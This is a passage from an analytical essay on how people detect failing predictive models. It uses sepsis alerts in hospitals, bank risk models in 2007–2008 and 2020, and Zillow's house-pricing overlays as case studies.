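In those answers, clinicians distinguished fairly well between right and wrong alerts. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they answered for patients whom the researchers later identified as having had sepsis. The published totals imply that they confirmed about 25% of the alerts they answered for other patients. These figures may overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because doctors' own orders helped determine who counted as having sepsis, as in the studies of Epic's model.

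Because acceptance rates differed so much between patients with and without sepsis, a fall in accuracy would show up in clinicians' answers, and nobody would have to wait for analysts to work out which patients had sepsis. About 27% of the patients with answered alerts had it. If that share halved and clinicians kept their habits, the confirmation rate would fall from 38% to about 32%. By the formula used earlier for the veterans, detecting that change would take about 480 answered alerts. An average hospital in the study would collect that many in six weeks, and all five together would in just over a week.

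Henry and colleagues do not report using the answers in this way, but the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails on the number of alerts, how well the alerts had performed and how clinicians had responded. The study ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 would have begun to test this arrangement.

Several features of TREWS might explain why clinicians answered its alerts. It marked patients with an icon and did not interrupt anyone. Before it went live at each hospital, the developers used that hospital's past records to set a threshold that would catch 80% of sepsis cases. They also ran it in the background while they met clinicians to explain it. About a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 12% for Epic's model at Michigan. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently, and TREWS also screened people who only visited the emergency department.

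In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom preferred TREWS to the fixed-rule alert it had replaced. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Most interviewees could not explain how TREWS differed internally from a set of rules. They had come to trust it through experience, colleagues' recommendations and published tests.

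The interviewees also valued being able to check an alert at the bedside. At the clinicians' suggestion, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them. This probably made its alerts more credible but gave clinicians somewhat less warning.

The hospitals did not vary these features separately, so nobody knows which mattered most. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to clinicians' involvement in the design, but says the contrast with Epic's model has no single cause. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also stood to earn money from TREWS.

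TREWS did not eliminate alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to answer an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, which fits the overload explanation. When patients had sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts in the evening or at night. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for those sepsis patients who lacked typical symptoms, which is when a doctor most needs a model's help.

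Too much trust could also make the answers uninformative. One interviewee feared that many colleagues would let a tool tell them what to do and "stop assessing". If they confirmed every alert, their answers would reveal as little about the model's accuracy as if they dismissed every one.

### Alerts that never appear

Clinicians can override or comment on an alert only if it appears. TREWS failed to flag 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, and counting responses to alerts could not have revealed them. When a model alerts too often, annoyed staff report it, as the nurses at Michigan did, but they have no alerts to complain about if it stops producing them.

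When an alert appears too often, people can notice and fix the problem quickly. One of the two health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied introduced an alert to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants. By mistake, it appeared for every adult. Complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours.

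*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* reports that a faulty reminder about aspirin and similar drugs at Brigham and Women's Hospital produced about 69,600 unnecessary alerts in 19 days, and users began to report it almost immediately. A lead-testing reminder at the same hospital failed to appear about 176,700 times in 850 days, and the researchers discovered the gap only from a graph of past alerts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much easier it is to notice extra alerts than missing ones, because there were about 3,700 extra aspirin reminders a day and only about 208 missing lead reminders a day.

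Override counts can even make a silent failure look like an improvement. If a model stops flagging patients it should flag, staff will have fewer alerts to override, and a hospital trying to reduce alert fatigue may welcome the drop. Mayo's team looked for sudden changes in either direction but concentrated on the most frequent alerts, so it probably would not have examined an alert that had nearly stopped.

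The remedy is to count alerts as well as responses, and to investigate when the number of alerts falls. Few hospitals seem to have relied on such checks. Of the 29 officials surveyed in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 24 had learned of faults from users and only six from reports on the system's performance.

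## Did banks and investors notice when their models failed in 2007 to 2008 and in 2020?

Banks can check some of their models much faster than hospitals can. A bank that trades bonds and shares usually knows by the evening how much it gained or lost that day, so it can compare any loss with its model's estimate.

The main model of this kind is value at risk (VaR), which uses past price movements to estimate how much a bank could lose over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR is $100 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100. Bankers call a day with a larger loss an exception, and supervisors require banks to count exceptions.

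A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with a sound 99% model should have at most one exception in most quarters. By chance, it would have two or more in about one quarter in eight, and four or more in fewer than one in 200. In the third quarter of 2007, as American mortgage investments lost value, large banks and securities firms had between two and sixteen exceptions, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), in which regulators from five countries compared eleven firms.

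Most of the firms nevertheless said that their VaR models had generally worked as expected. They blamed the exceptions mainly on price swings much larger than any in their historical data, in effect a distribution shift. When firms recalculated VaR with recent prices, it rose by 30% to 80% at most of them and by at least 200% at one extreme.

The largest losses came from investments whose risk VaR measured poorly. Banks had bought many subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) and turned them into securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. They then combined these securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each CDO into slices called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. The "super-senior" tranche took losses last, so rating agencies gave it their highest grade.

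Super-senior tranches were new and rarely traded, so they had little price history. Some firms used the history of top-rated corporate bonds instead, in effect training a model on one population and applying it to another with the same rating. But a corporate bond depends mostly on how one company performs, whereas a super-senior tranche is exposed to many mortgages failing together. The tranche also becomes more sensitive to defaults as losses use up the tranches below it.

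Some firms also kept valuing these tranches at or near their full original price after the mortgages behind them had begun to fail. An investment whose recorded price doesn't change shows no loss and can't cause an exception, so these firms got no warning from exceptions, much like a hospital whose alerts have silently stopped appearing. Some firms eventually corrected old prices all at once, which produced sudden large losses.

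### What distinguished the eleven firms

Regulators in the Senior Supervisors Group sent the firms a questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007. They found that some firms had recognised the growing risks and reduced them, some had recognised and accepted them, and others had not fully recognised them in time. The group does not name the firms or say how many fell into each category.

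By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually all firms were discussing changes in the market. At some firms, staff had raised concerns with them as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firm up to a year to sell or insure its riskiest investments while that was still cheap. At others, the discussion reached senior managers only in 2007, when it was becoming too late.

American records also suggest that recognition was widespread. *Early 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, cites a January 2007 memorandum by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Senior risk officers at the five largest investment banks had told the SEC that they expected more failures among subprime lenders, and the staff described a "broad recognition" that many small lenders' businesses were no longer viable. By the end of September 2008, one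 of the five banks, Lehman Brothers, was bankrupt, and two others, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, had each agreed to a sale to a larger bank.

Bankers could recognise that subprime lenders were in trouble without detecting that a model had become unreliable. A banker could expect more lenders to fail and still believe a super-senior tranche was safe, because the model and the rating both implied that losses would never reach it.

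Firms that did better tested that belief. They distrusted credit ratings and had their own specialists study the mortgages behind each security. A few had built models to value super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007. These second models helped people see what was wrong with the first ones, and the firms that had them generally avoided large unexpected losses.

Some firms made their traders sell part of a holding just to find out what a buyer would pay. Others watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral (assets pledged against a loan). With either method, firms could get evidence about current prices without waiting for borrowers to default.

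Better-performing firms also shared information between departments. Staff who dealt with consumer loans noticed early that default rates were changing, and some firms used this information to limit the mortgages they were collecting for new CDOs. At other firms, managers in one department knew that lenders had relaxed their standards while colleagues in another kept buying the loans.

The worst-hit firms tended to accept the output of their main risk system without challenge. At some firms, risk managers had tried to present scenarios with large price falls, but senior managers dismissed the scenarios as too extreme.

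This comparison supports the idea that human judgment helped, but hindsight seriously weakens it. The regulators interviewed managers after the losses, when everyone knew which firms had done well, and successful managers had an incentive to credit good judgment rather than luck. The Senior Supervisors Group also finished its analysis before the turmoil ended, as it warned, so a firm that looked prudent at the end of 2007 could still have failed in 2008.

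### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that acted on early losses. Documents and testimony that the US Senate later published support the usual story that its chief financial officer, David Viniar, noticed ten straight days of mortgage losses in December 2006 and called a meeting. They offer less support for the rest of the story, that he got the bank out before the market collapsed.

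In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Viniar said that Goldman revalued almost all its investments at market prices every day, and that he read the resulting profits and losses himself. In December he saw a pattern of daily losses on mortgage products. He told Senate investigators that the losses had lasted ten days, according to the subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

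Ten losing days in a row are fairly strong evidence that something has changed. If a department normally loses money on four days in ten, and each day is independent of the last, it would have such a run in only about one year in 65. Viniar got this evidence in two weeks, whereas a clinician following five patients a week would need years to confirm a modest change in a risk model's accuracy. He also had market prices. The ABX index, which launched in January 2006 and tracked the cost of insuring subprime mortgage securities, had fallen in November.

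The meeting took place on 14 December. That day Daniel Sparks, who ran the mortgage department, emailed colleagues a list of what it had to do, starting with reducing its exposure. Viniar confirmed Sparks's summary the next day and wrote that the bank's position in the index was "reasonably sensible but is just too big", and that the markets were probably heading for greater distress. These emails are good evidence because Sparks and Viniar wrote them before they knew what would happen.

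However, most of the mortgage department was already pessimistic by the middle of 2006. In September, its managers discussed whether to sell their holdings or "double down", and the department agreed on a new CDO that would pass $1.2 billion of the risk to investors. A week before Viniar's meeting, another executive, Thomas Montag, complained that the department had not kept up its efforts to sell. But Peter Ostrem, who ran the desk that created CDOs, thought the trouble was temporary and wanted to make more.

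Viniar therefore contributed mainly by using his authority to make a divided department sell. A junior analyst with the same information would have lacked that authority. In his testimony, Viniar described the aim as getting "closer to home", meaning closer to a position that would neither gain nor lose much if prices fell.

Goldman went well beyond that. By the end of February 2007, its mortgage department had moved from a $6 billion bet on subprime mortgages to a $10 billion bet against them. Emails listed among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) give the same figures. Viniar testified that the portfolio was "on occasion" positioned to profit from falling prices and that the bank's success had nothing to do with betting. But Joshua Birnbaum, the trader who handled the index, later wrote that he had concluded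 the bank should "get VERY short", which means betting heavily on a fall. Although Goldman is now remembered for its caution, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that the bank's own measure of its total risk, company-wide VaR, had reached a record by February, mainly because of this bet.

The mortgage crisis hurt Goldman too. Goldman Sachs (2017) reports a net loss of about $1.7 billion on residential mortgage products in 2008, after net revenue of less than $500 million in 2007, and denies having had any special information that the housing market would collapse. In November 2007, someone at the bank wrote in an internal email, "Of course we didn't dodge the mortgage mess," and added that the bank had lost money on mortgages and then made more by betting against them. Goldman had also protected itself partly by selling mortgage investments to its clients, which transferred much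 of the risk to them without eliminating it.

Goldman's decision also looks good in hindsight because mortgage prices kept falling. If they had recovered in the spring of 2007, the December meeting would have looked like an overreaction and the $10 billion bet would have looked reckless. Nobody has counted how often a bank sold after ten bad days, only for prices to rise, so the case shows that people can act on an early warning but not how reliable such warnings are.

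### Firms that saw the danger and kept the risk

In 2007, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS were warning about subprime mortgages, but their warnings did not stop the teams that dealt in CDOs and mortgage securities from asking to take more risk and adding to the danger. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* summarises the bank's own inquiry, which criticised the investment bank's dependence on VaR and its focus on profit.

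The crisis also spread from subprime mortgages to the rest of the American housing market, then to securities backed by car loans, student loans and credit card debt (Swiss Federal Banking Commission, 2008). UBS stopped including its American mortgage investments in its daily VaR only in the first quarter of 2008, after heavy losses. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports the bank's explanation that VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable way to control them.

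Merrill Lynch and Citigroup reduced their mortgage exposure in some departments and increased it in others. Both banks and UBS had trouble selling super-senior tranches and ended up holding more and more of them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that many bankers apparently believed these tranches would turn out well. HousingWire reports that Merrill's chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, was "startled" to learn that the bank had $30.4 billion in mortgage-related securities. Until he knew that, he couldn't judge whether the bank's models understated its risk.

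The insurer AIG acted earlier than most and still came close to collapse. It had sold guarantees against losses on super-senior tranches, and in 2006 it began to cut back on selling new guarantees. Wall Street firms responded by keeping more of the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, a finance professor who had designed AIG's model for the guarantees, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this seemed "kind of odd, given everything we had seen". But AIG was still liable for the guarantees it had already sold, and the US government had to rescue the company in September 2008.

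Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, who managed two hedge funds (private investment funds) at Bear Stearns, are the clearest example of people who noticed a problem but did not act openly on it. In April 2007, analysts told them that the funds' investments had fallen sharply in value. Tannin emailed Cioffi from a personal account that the market looked "pretty damn ugly" and that they should close the funds if the analysis was anywhere close to right. A few days later, he told investors that the managers were "very comfortable with exactly where we are".

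Cioffi had already moved some of his own money out of the riskier fund. When other banks put low prices on the funds' investments, he disputed those prices and asked Bear Stearns to use values from his team's model, which implied smaller losses. The pricing committee refused. A jury later acquitted both men of fraud. Whatever their intentions, their emails show that a person can suspect a market has broken down and still argue for a model that makes the losses look smaller.

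Even people who noticed early and had no investments to defend could misjudge how serious the problem was. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained".

### How lenders broke the models of mortgage default

Bankers also relied on models that predicted which mortgages would default, and lenders helped make those models wrong. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, traced the problem to securitization, or bundling loans and selling them to investors.

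A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to find out things that never appear in the data, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. A lender that sells the loan is paid according to what investors can see, such as the borrower's credit score, and has less reason to investigate anything else. As more lenders sold their loans, the people who got mortgages became riskier than earlier borrowers with the same recorded characteristics.

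Suppose 100 applicants all have the same credit score. Twenty have insecure jobs and a 30% risk of default, and the other 80 have a 5% risk. A careful lender turns down the twenty, so 5% of its borrowers default. A lender that doesn't ask about jobs accepts everyone, and 10% default. A model trained on the careful lender's loans would predict a 5% risk for all 100 applicants, because their recorded data are identical.

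This is concept shift, since the same inputs now imply a higher risk. Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted when securitization was low underpredicted defaults when it was high. The errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom unrecorded information mattered most. Interest rates also predicted default less well, as one would expect if lenders were no longer using what they knew about a borrower to set the rate.

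An and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 2006. Its predictions were about 40% too low. Falling house prices probably explain part of the error, since many people who borrowed in 2006 soon owed more than their homes were worth. Mortgage default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitization, so lenders' incentives can't be the only cause.

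Loan officers at these lenders were well placed to detect the shift, because they knew they had stopped checking whether borrowers' jobs were secure, just as a nurse knows when the laboratory has changed a test. But their employers were making money from the change, so the officers had little reason to report it, and the investors who would bear the losses saw only the recorded data. Finlayson and colleagues' advice to hospitals assumes that front-line staff want the model to work, which may not hold at a lender that sells its loans.

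### August 2007, when the models' users caused the shift

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares, known to investors as "quants", had unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive.

The likely cause was that many of the funds had similar models and therefore held similar shares. If one large fund has to raise cash, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against. The shares it sells fall in price and the ones it buys rise, so every similar fund loses money at once. Some of those funds then sell too, which makes the losses worse. The models had learned from past data in which their users were not all trying to close the same positions at once.

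In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) tested this explanation without access to the funds' records. They simulated portfolios based on five well-known characteristics of shares, such as a low price compared with the company's accounting value, and looked for when these portfolios lost money. They also used records of individual trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy, which profits by trading with people in a hurry to buy or sell.

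Their results point to a brief sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market-makers seem to have temporarily withdrawn money, which left fewer buyers for the shares that funds were selling. The researchers also found signs that funds began to unwind these portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year. This evidence is indirect but fits the explanation well.

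The funds' managers almost certainly noticed. Khandani and Lo quote Viniar, the Goldman executive who had acted on mortgage losses eight months earlier, as describing "25-standard deviation moves" on several days in a row. A standard deviation measures the usual size of a price movement. If price movements followed the bell curve, the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss on any given day would be a decimal point followed by 137 zeros and a 3. One such day is enough to show that the model's assumptions are wrong. The moves surprised Goldman even though it had noticed the shift in mortgages early.

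Deciding what to do was much harder because two different causes would have produced the same losses. A manager should have sold as soon as possible if the models had stopped working for good, but waited if other funds' sales had pushed prices away from their normal levels for a few days. Khandani and Lo describe the disruption as temporary, so a manager who sold at the worst moment made a temporary loss permanent.

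Her decision to sell would also have affected other funds. A fund that abandons a trading model by selling its shares pushes losses on to other users of similar models, whereas a hospital that switches off a failing sepsis model does not make the model worse at other hospitals. Human judgment can therefore protect one fund while increasing the danger to others.

### The pandemic and the missing defaults

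In 2020 governments announced the shift, so bankers did not have to discover it from their own cases. Banks use expected-loss models to estimate how much borrowers will fail to repay, and they must set that amount aside as a provision. These models use an economic forecast and were fitted to data from earlier recessions, when defaults rose with unemployment.

American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. But the US government increased unemployment benefits, many European governments paid the wages of workers with nothing to do, and lenders let people postpone repayments. As a result, many people who would have defaulted in an ordinary recession did not. The same unemployment rate now implied a lower risk of default, which is another case of concept shift.

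Bankers responded with overlays, which are manual adjustments to a model's output, usually across a whole portfolio. Zillow later made similar adjustments to its house-price estimates. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of personal loans and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. Its model predicts that 2% will default when unemployment is 4%, plus another 0.3% for each additional percentage point of unemployment. If unemployment reaches 14%, predicted defaults rise to 5% and the provision rises from £200 million to £500 million. If managers believe that income support will prevent two-thirds of the additional defaults, they can subtract an overlay of £200 million, leaving £300 million.

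Managers had little data from which to estimate the "two-thirds", because no earlier recession had combined such high unemployment with such generous support. They also could not be sure whether the support was preventing defaults or only delaying them. As the economy recovered, the models began to produce much lower estimates of the provisions needed. Many banks then used overlays in the other direction, to keep provisions high in case defaults rose when the support ended.

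Payment holidays also removed a useful warning. Lenders usually learn that a borrower is in difficulty when she misses a payment, but these borrowers had permission to postpone theirs. A loan officer could not tell from a borrower's account whether she had lost her income or had accepted the offer as a precaution.

Some banks reported that their models had become less accurate. The survey behind the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Finextra reports that over a third of them said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models, which would be at least nine banks. People at these banks knew about a problem, but the survey does not show whether a member of staff or a routine check found it first. It also does not show that the other banks' models were fine.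 Many loans take more than a year to go bad, so a bank answering in 2020 could not yet have known how well its default models were doing.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, set aside more for bad loans in 2020 than it turned out to need. It added about $12 billion to its reserves that year and released about the same amount in 2021. Its loan losses, after recoveries, fell from $5.3 billion in 2020 to $2.9 billion in 2021. The reserves combined the models' output with managers' adjustments, so these totals do not show which of the two was too high.

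A bank can calculate a provision correctly and still have it turn out too high. Suppose a bank saw a 70% chance of losing $5 billion and a 30% chance that support would end early and cost it $40 billion. Its expected loss would be $15.5 billion, about three times the loss in the more likely case. It is therefore as risky to judge the bankers of 2020 by what happened in 2021 as it is to praise Goldman because mortgage prices fell.

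Overlays could also be the right size in total but cover the wrong loans. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, later criticised broad overlays that banks had not linked to the borrowers most exposed to a new risk. A restaurant and a supermarket might have had similar records before the pandemic but very different prospects in 2020. If a bank added the same percentage to its provisions for both, it would set aside too little for the restaurant and too much for the supermarket. The increase also wouldn't help the bank decide which customer to contact before the payment holidays ended.

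## What happened when Zillow adjusted its pricing algorithm?

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, began buying and reselling houses in 2018 and announced in November 2021 that it would stop. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company could not forecast house prices well enough. Shareholders who are suing Zillow allege instead that managers had raised the algorithm's prices with overlays, much as bankers had adjusted their models' output in 2020, and ignored staff who said the company was paying too much.

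Through Zillow Offers, Zillow bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and put them back on the market. It wanted to earn its money from a fee similar to an estate agent's commission, and from selling mortgages and other services to people who were moving. It aimed to keep its average profit or loss on resales within 2% of a home's price, before interest.

Zillow (2021) told investors that it had to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead to stay that close to breaking even. If it bought a $400,000 home expecting prices to rise 6% before it resold, and they rose only 2%, it would get $16,000 less than planned, twice the 2% margin.

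Zillow's pricing started with the Zestimate, its website's estimate of a home's current value. The median error was 2.65% for homes already on the market and 7.26% for other homes, according to Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*). Pricing staff and an inspection could improve the estimate before Zillow made a final offer, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.

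Pricing errors also did not cancel out. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. Its offers are right on average, but only the second owner accepts, so Zillow loses $20,000. Economists call this the winner's curse. Only about 10% of the owners who seriously sought an offer from Zillow accepted it.

The winner's curse makes a pricing model's accuracy hard to judge. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, Zillow's chief analytics officer, said that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. But that figure excludes the homes Zillow bought, for which its offers were more likely to be too high.

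### From unwanted profits to closure

In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its opening offer for eligible homes in some cities, without a pricing expert adjusting it first. The company still inspected a home before making a final offer, and analysts still priced many homes.

House prices were then rising faster than Zillow's models predicted. The company made 5.49% before interest on the homes it sold in the first quarter, far above its target. The profit was a sign that its offers were too low, and it bought fewer homes than it had planned. In May the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told investors that Zillow was refining its models to catch up with prices. In June it launched a new neural-network Zestimate, which it said reacted faster to the market.

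Jeremy Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) sets out the shareholders' case, relying on five anonymous former employees and on newspaper reports. It alleges that managers concluded that Zillow was "under-modeling" the rise in prices and then launched Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with a larger rival, Opendoor. Under the project, Zillow's system automatically added money to the prices its algorithm and analysts had worked out. A former data scientist recalled that the first of these overlays, around the end of May, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that by July the total increase was 7% to 8%.

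The table shows how many homes Zillow bought and sold in 2021.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 1,965 |
| April to June | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 |
| October to December | 8,594 | 8,353 |

Zillow could not renovate homes as quickly as it bought them. A former manager said the number of homes his teams had to renovate each month rose from 70–80 to about 300. The complaint also alleges that Zillow cut its payments to contractors, so that it could deduct less for repairs from its offers, and that many contractors then refused its jobs. On 18 October the company said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year, and blamed the backlog.

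Two weeks later, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or 2,000 people (The Real Deal, 2022). It also reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It kept buying homes after the pause because it had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to.

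Zillow (2022) reported that resale prices had been higher than expected and that its write-downs were $405 million, about $160 million less than forecast. The division that included Zillow Offers still lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Zillow lost an average of $24,738, or 6.19%, before interest on each home it sold in the last quarter.

### Who noticed the high prices

According to the former employees, staff noticed the problem within weeks. One of them, an analyst, priced homes in a spreadsheet, and the system then added an amount he could not change. It once added $75,000 to a home he had valued at $800,000. At first, in about March, the system added money to around 10% of offers. That share rose to almost half by the summer and 90% by September.

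The analyst told his manager, who never followed up. He and his colleagues also complained to the machine learning team in an internal chat channel, but the team insisted the amounts were correct. When the data scientist asked whether Zillow was worried about overpricing, his supervisor replied that the company had a bigger appetite for risk.

According to this account, the analysts noticed a problem and traced it to the right part of the system, but could not get that part changed. They apparently had only a chat channel, whereas the nurses at Michigan had a committee that could pause their sepsis alerts.

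The analyst's evidence has weaknesses. The shareholders' lawyers chose which former employees to quote. Zillow assessed this analyst partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so the additions made his record look worse. He reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at his price. But overpriced homes are the most likely to remain unsold, so this review would make the additions look too large even if they were right on average.

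Zillow's results would have reassured its managers for several months. In August the company reported a profit of 5.76% on the homes it had sold between April and June. It must have bought nearly all of those homes before the larger overlays began, so the figure did not reflect the prices it was now paying. Barton told investors that Zillow was back on track to buy 5,000 homes a month. By the time the homes bought that summer were ready for resale, Zillow owned thousands more.

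Analysts outside the company found a quicker test, which was to look at Zillow's public asking prices instead of waiting for the homes to sell. On 4 October analysts at RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, warned that Zillow had probably paid too much for many homes, judging by how far it was cutting its asking prices in Phoenix. On 1 November news outlets reported that another bank, KeyBanc, had found that Zillow was advertising 66% of its homes for less than it had paid, by an average of 4.5%.

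### What the courts have decided

Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter the day after it announced the closure. The lawsuit covers people who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. It accuses Zillow of misleading these investors by crediting better pricing models for home purchases that resulted from the overlays.

In December 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed most of the claims to proceed (*Order*, 2022). It dismissed only the claims about two statements the chief operating officer had made at a conference, because they concerned the future. It held that Zillow's other statements could plausibly have misled a reasonable investor. At that stage, however, a judge must assume that the complaint's allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Zillow overpaid because of the overlays.

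Zillow told the court that there was "no distinction" between adjusting its algorithm and adding the overlays. The judge set this argument aside because it contradicted the complaint, which describes the overlays as human decisions. But the complaint also partly supports Zillow's view. The analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he could give no specific basis. If he was right, Zillow was overriding one forecast with another and overruling its own pricing analysts.

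The dispute has since been about whether the shareholders can sue as a group. The district court allowed them to in August 2024 and, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman (2024), paused the case that November until the appeal was resolved. The appeal court upheld the decision in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow’s Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court*, Zillow's lawyer argued that the company's trouble with pricing was already public and that its share price had been stable then. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) records that the appeal court refused to rehear the case in January 2026 and that Zillow asked the Supreme Court in June to review it.

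A verdict may not settle what went wrong with the prices, because the legal question is whether Zillow misled investors. The internal records that lawyers produce at a trial could be more informative.

### Did the algorithm fail, or did people spoil it?

Barton blamed forecasting, telling investors that Zillow had been wrong about future prices "in both directions" by much more than it had thought possible. Parker said the forecasts had lagged behind rising prices in the first half of the year, and that price growth then slowed sharply. This would count as two concept shifts in a few months, since the same house implied a different future price each time.

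The profits early in the year are good evidence that the forecasts were too low at first. The losses in the autumn are much weaker evidence about the algorithm, because they reflect the prices Zillow actually paid, including any overlay. The closure doesn't prove that the forecasts were beyond repair either. Barton said on the same call that Zillow could fix its forecasting in most markets, but that it could not avoid the amount of money it would have to put at risk as the business grew.

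Others blame managers. A Business Insider article quoted in the complaint attributed the losses to "the overexuberance of human managers". A rough calculation partly supports this view. If Zillow lost 6.19% on each home and the overlays had added 7% to 8% to its offers, it would have made a profit of about 1% to 2% on the same homes at the original prices, which was within the target.

But the calculation assumes that the owners would have sold for less, and many would have refused. It also relies on one former employee's memory of the average overlay. And the algorithm was already pricing homes too low before Project Ketchup began, so managers cannot have spoiled one that was working well.

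The published figures best fit a third explanation, in which managers correctly saw that prices had risen above the model's estimates but then adjusted too far. An overlay of 4% would have cut Zillow's profit from about 5.5% to about 1.5%, which was within its target. Raising the overlay to between 7% and 8% would have produced a loss of 1.5% to 2.5%, even if nothing else had changed.

The actual loss was about four percentage points larger than that. Slower growth in prices probably explains much of the difference, because an overlay that suited the spring could be far too high by the autumn. The renovation backlog would have added to it. Estimates in the complaint of the cost of holding an unsold home run from $100 to $300 a day, so an extra month would cost $3,000 to $9,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the price of a typical home. (Some of this may be interest, which Zillow's profit figures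 leave out.)

Zillow may also have corrected the same error twice. The new Zestimate was supposed to respond faster to rising prices, and it arrived within weeks of the first overlay. If managers based the overlays on the old model's errors, they would have added money for a rise in prices that the new model had already taken into account. American probation officers made a similar mistake when they raised people's risk categories for drug problems that their scoring tool had already counted.

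"Overcorrected" may be too kind a word if managers were not trying to correct the forecast. To correct an offer, Zillow should raise it only until it matches what the company expects to get for the home, after costs. If the aim is to win over more sellers, there is no such limit, since a higher offer will nearly always attract a few more. The complaint alleges that local managers described the overpayment as deliberate, and that its purpose was to gain market share. The data scientist also thought that the overlays stayed in place after August, when Zillow was on course to meet its purchase target. Zillow's lawyers reply that nothing in the complaint shows the company was creating demand rather than responding to existing demand in a competitive market.

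An analyst could use Zillow's records to distinguish between these explanations. For each offer, the analyst would need the algorithm's original forecast, the price staff worked out, the overlay and the home's eventual sale price. If the original forecasts were too high for homes bought in the summer, the algorithm failed and would have lost money even without the managers' changes. If the forecasts were about right all year, the model was sound and the managers' changes caused the losses, though the early profits make this unlikely. If the forecasts were too low in the spring and about right by late summer, managers saw a real shift but adjusted too much or for too long.

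The comparison would have to include homes whose owners refused Zillow's offer, because of the winner's curse. For the months when the system was adding money to only about half of the offers, an analyst could also compare homes in the same city and week with and without an addition, although Zillow did not choose at random which homes received one. To learn the managers' motive, she would need documents showing how they set the size of the overlays. Basing them on the model's recent errors would suggest an honest correction, while basing them on the number of homes Zillow wanted to buy would suggest a pursuit of volume.

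### When adjusting a forecast helps

Many companies routinely let staff adjust a computer's forecasts. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand at four supply-chain companies with the actual demand. At three of the companies, staff adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction, which the researchers saw as a sign of general optimism.

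Zillow's overlays were both large and upward, so the study is not clear evidence for or against them. Large adjustments may help because people make them only when they know something important, and Zillow's managers did have a good reason to raise offers in the spring. The warning about optimism applies better to the later increases, because by then the first one had probably closed most of the gap.

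The comparison is also loose because a planner who raises a product's forecast may know that the company is about to advertise it, whereas an overlay added to thousands of offers is not based on such knowledge of each home. It is closer to the broad overlays of 2020, which banks could get right in total and still apply to the wrong loans.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) let randomly chosen lenders adjust the output of an AI-based credit model. This discretion improved the results. Because of the random assignment, their field experiment is much stronger evidence about the effect of human judgment than a single company's failure, where many things changed at once.

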